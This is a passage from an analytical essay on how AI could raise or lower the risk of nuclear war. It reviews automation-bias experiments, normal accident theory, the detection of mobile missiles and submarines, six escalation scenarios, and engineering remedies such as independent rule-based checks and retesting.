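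None of these experiments gives an error rate for nuclear warning. The cadets and the drone participants answered before they saw the advice, which may have made them more willing to stand by their answers. In a warning centre, the machine's alert usually comes first. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software reported nothing. These are the errors to expect from a filter that removes too much or a summary that is incomplete. However, the officers of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov in 1983, rejected false alarms under far more pressure than any laboratory can create.

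The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would add to this evidence only if an investigation established what part software played in choosing the target.

### Accidents in which no part fails

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied whole systems rather than the single person and machine involved in automation bias. In his normal accident theory, he argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system that is both complex, so that its parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Maas and colleagues apply the theory to nuclear forces and note that an added safety device can increase the overall risk by making the system more complicated and harder to understand, or by encouraging people to rely on the device.

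*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes several accidents in which every part did what its specification required. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software treated a normal vibration in the landing legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. In another accident, a Navy pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as instructed. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something blocked the first. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

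Engineers used Leveson's method to look for such problems in the US missile-defence system. She cannot show the real design, so she illustrates the kind of problem they found with a fictional system. If its software identified a threat, it would send a command enabling the launcher to fire. If it later classified the object as friendly, it would send a command over a different channel to disable the launcher. A delay on the first channel could make the commands arrive in the wrong order and leave the launcher enabled.

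All of these could happen with hand-written rules, as could the two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

A learned model makes it harder to predict how the components of a system will interact. An engineer has to know how each component will respond to another's unusual outputs, and nobody can list those responses for a deep network. An update can also change them all at once. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries that errors could spread through several connected models and produce effects that nobody would have predicted from any one of them.

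Even if an accident is inevitable, it might happen next year or in ten thousand years, and a government cannot use the theory to tell which. Leveson herself mostly credits conservative engineering for the fact that no false alarm has yet led to disaster, so design evidently matters. Designers also have some choice over how tightly systems are coupled. A learned model that sends a report to an analyst is much less dangerous than the same model connected to machinery.

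### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

A state can wait out an uncertain warning if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Much of that confidence comes from mobile launchers and submarines, whose positions an attacker does not know. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make these much easier to find, so that a preventive strike would carry a much lower risk of retaliation. A state that feared such a strike might then fire early.

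How good the surveillance would have to be depends on the size of the hidden force. Suppose an attacker finds and destroys each of $n$ weapons with probability $s$, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is $s^n$, so for an even chance of destroying them all the attacker needs

$$s = 0.5^{1/n}$$

Against 100 mobile launchers, $s$ must be 99.3 per cent, compared with 84 per cent against four submarines and 50 per cent against one. A large, dispersed force is therefore hard to eliminate even with excellent surveillance, while a country with one or two submarines at sea is much more vulnerable to a moderate improvement. Assuming independence overstates the defender's security, because a new method that could reveal every submarine would tend to succeed or fail against all of them together.

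Fear of a new method for tracking nuclear forces can do harm before the method works. Shanahan worries that a state would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. Maas and colleagues point out that underwater drones sent only to monitor an opponent's submarines could look like scouts for a first strike.

Defenders can use the same technology. HCSS's *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025) treats new technology as a possible way to protect retaliatory forces, as well as a way to strike first or disrupt command. A mobile missile unit could use software to plan less predictable routes or to place decoys where they would fool an image-recognition network. Maas and colleagues also cite the view that a shortage of reliable images of mobile launchers will be a lasting obstacle to targeting them. The network that found missile sites in south-eastern China was looking for fixed sites, which are easier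 to spot, and satellite photographs do not show submerged submarines. The argument that machine learning will expose retaliatory forces is stronger as an account of what a frightened government might do than as a forecast of what sensors will find.

### Six scenarios

Maas and colleagues set out six ways in which AI could contribute to nuclear war. Sorting them by the kind of algorithm involved shows that several do not need a new one:

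| Scenario | Does the class of algorithm matter? |
|---|---|
| AI authorises launches, or chooses targets without supervision | Partly. Fixed rules could do it, but learned models are harder to predict |
| Leaders decide under more time pressure | Little. Any fast automation can cause it |
| AI fails or misleads in systems around NC3, such as power grids and intelligence computers | Partly. Any software can fail, but a learned model may fail less visibly |
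| False information distorts the picture that leaders see | Yes. Models that generate text, audio and video make it much cheaper |
| AI helps an attacker break into NC3 | Yes. Language models that operate software have changed this most |
| AI threatens retaliatory forces or otherwise upsets the nuclear balance | Yes, where it depends on recognising objects in sensor data |

Governments have paid the most attention to the first scenario by promising to keep humans in control, although Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions. Their assessment of the fifth scenario has become outdated the fastest. In 2023 they saw no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. Britain's tests of the Astra models show that the ability exists, though not that states are using it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*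 (2026), AI could improve cyber defence but could also give an adversary new ways to threaten command and control. It is still uncertain which effect will be larger.

The fourth scenario includes what Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a war between two others. Shanahan gives the example of a fabricated recording of a political or military leader during a crisis.

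Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in a SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, concentrate on AI outside nuclear systems. They ask whether it creates new risks, worsens old ones, or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. Most of their examples show AI worsening old risks. US early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If an attacker used AI to disrupt a satellite that served both purposes, its owner might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack, but it might do the same if the attacker hit the satellite with an ordinary missile.

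They also think that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. This risk does depend on the algorithm, because an officer can question a list of rules. Language models have further problems. Jensen and colleagues cite a test based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Payne reports that the models in Lamparth's simulated crisis could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Staff who wanted to know how a particular leader would react might therefore get a fluent answer that describes a generic leader.

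*Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study by RAND's European branch for the British Foreign Office, also deals with non-nuclear command systems, but it looks beyond algorithms to the computing and communications infrastructure these systems use. Much of that infrastructure belongs to civilian companies and is outside the armed forces' direct control. The study starts from the fair premise that the combined effect of these trends on the risk of a first strike or escalation is not well understood.

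Snyder and Blanc argue in *Unraveling Entanglement* that concern about inadvertent escalation from mixing nuclear and conventional systems is overstated and that the risks are manageable. The case for worry is strongest where a conventional attack would blind a nuclear-armed state, and much weaker where the two kinds of force only share a network that has backups.

Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. He also accepts that it could improve early warning and help verify arms-control agreements, but he expects the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement to outweigh the benefits. He considers language models a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear forces suggests, because their output can enter an assessment without anyone labelling it as AI-generated. In September 2025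 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That same month the Space Force accepted warning software that its contractor advertises as using machine learning throughout, so his statement is true only if processing satellite data does not count as putting AI directly into NC3.

### Remedies and their costs

Leveson would keep AI out of NC3 altogether. She argues that these systems need the most rigorous engineering, which rules out technology whose safety nobody can assure, and that designers should use hardware instead of software wherever the hardware is easier to assure. Her best evidence is the design that prevents accidental detonation, which relies on simple mechanical devices and has worked in several serious accidents with bombs.

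Excluding learned models would mean losing some functions, and Leveson accepts that some compromises will be necessary. A warning centre might have to tolerate more false tracks and do worse against dim, manoeuvring missiles. The United States would probably also have to remove software it has just installed. A ban on "AI" would be a poor way to exclude programs that are hard to check, because the simplest learned classifiers are easier to check than a large expert system. A rule based on what engineers can demonstrate about a program would serve Leveson's purpose better. Neither the ban nor this rule would cover the conventional and intelligence systems that supply nuclear staffs with information.

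A less drastic course is to limit learned models to advice. This keeps most of their benefits but makes safety depend on the person who receives the advice. The experiments show that this person needs access to the original data, training in automation bias, and time. An officer could also record a judgement before seeing the model's, which would at least preserve an independent opinion. Each of these measures uses up some of the minutes that the software was supposed to save. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses a language model in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would be easy to do and would help readers know where to be suspicious, but it wouldn't show them what the model had left out.

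Engineers could also keep an independent check based on fixed rules. Suppose a learned model misses 1 launch in 100, a fixed rule misses 5 in 100, and their errors are independent. If an alert requires both, the centre misses about 6 launches in 100. If either one is enough, it misses only 1 in 2,000, but all of the rule's false alarms come back. A reasonable compromise would be to show operators a track when either system flags it, but pass the warning on only if both systems agree and radar confirms it. Operators would then have more tracks to check, and engineers would have two systems to maintain. The rule must also use different data from the model, or a single faulty sensor could cause errors in both, much as one chip produced two false reports in June 1980.

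Retesting after every change suits learned models best, since an update can alter their behaviour anywhere. It can take tens of thousands of trials, and it delays improvements and security fixes. Skipping it is also risky, because people adjust their trust to what they know about a system, and an officer who relies on last year's test results lacks the evidence to trust this year's model. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. In a mine-detection task described in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who did not know an automated aid's false-alarm rate drifted towards its way of answering, while those who knew the rate did not.

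Testing the new model alone would miss problems like the two launcher commands that could arrive in the wrong order. Finding such problems requires analyzing and testing the whole chain from sensor to command post, preferably on a separate test system like the one the Air Force set up after the 1979 false alarm. The test system would need to change whenever the live one did.
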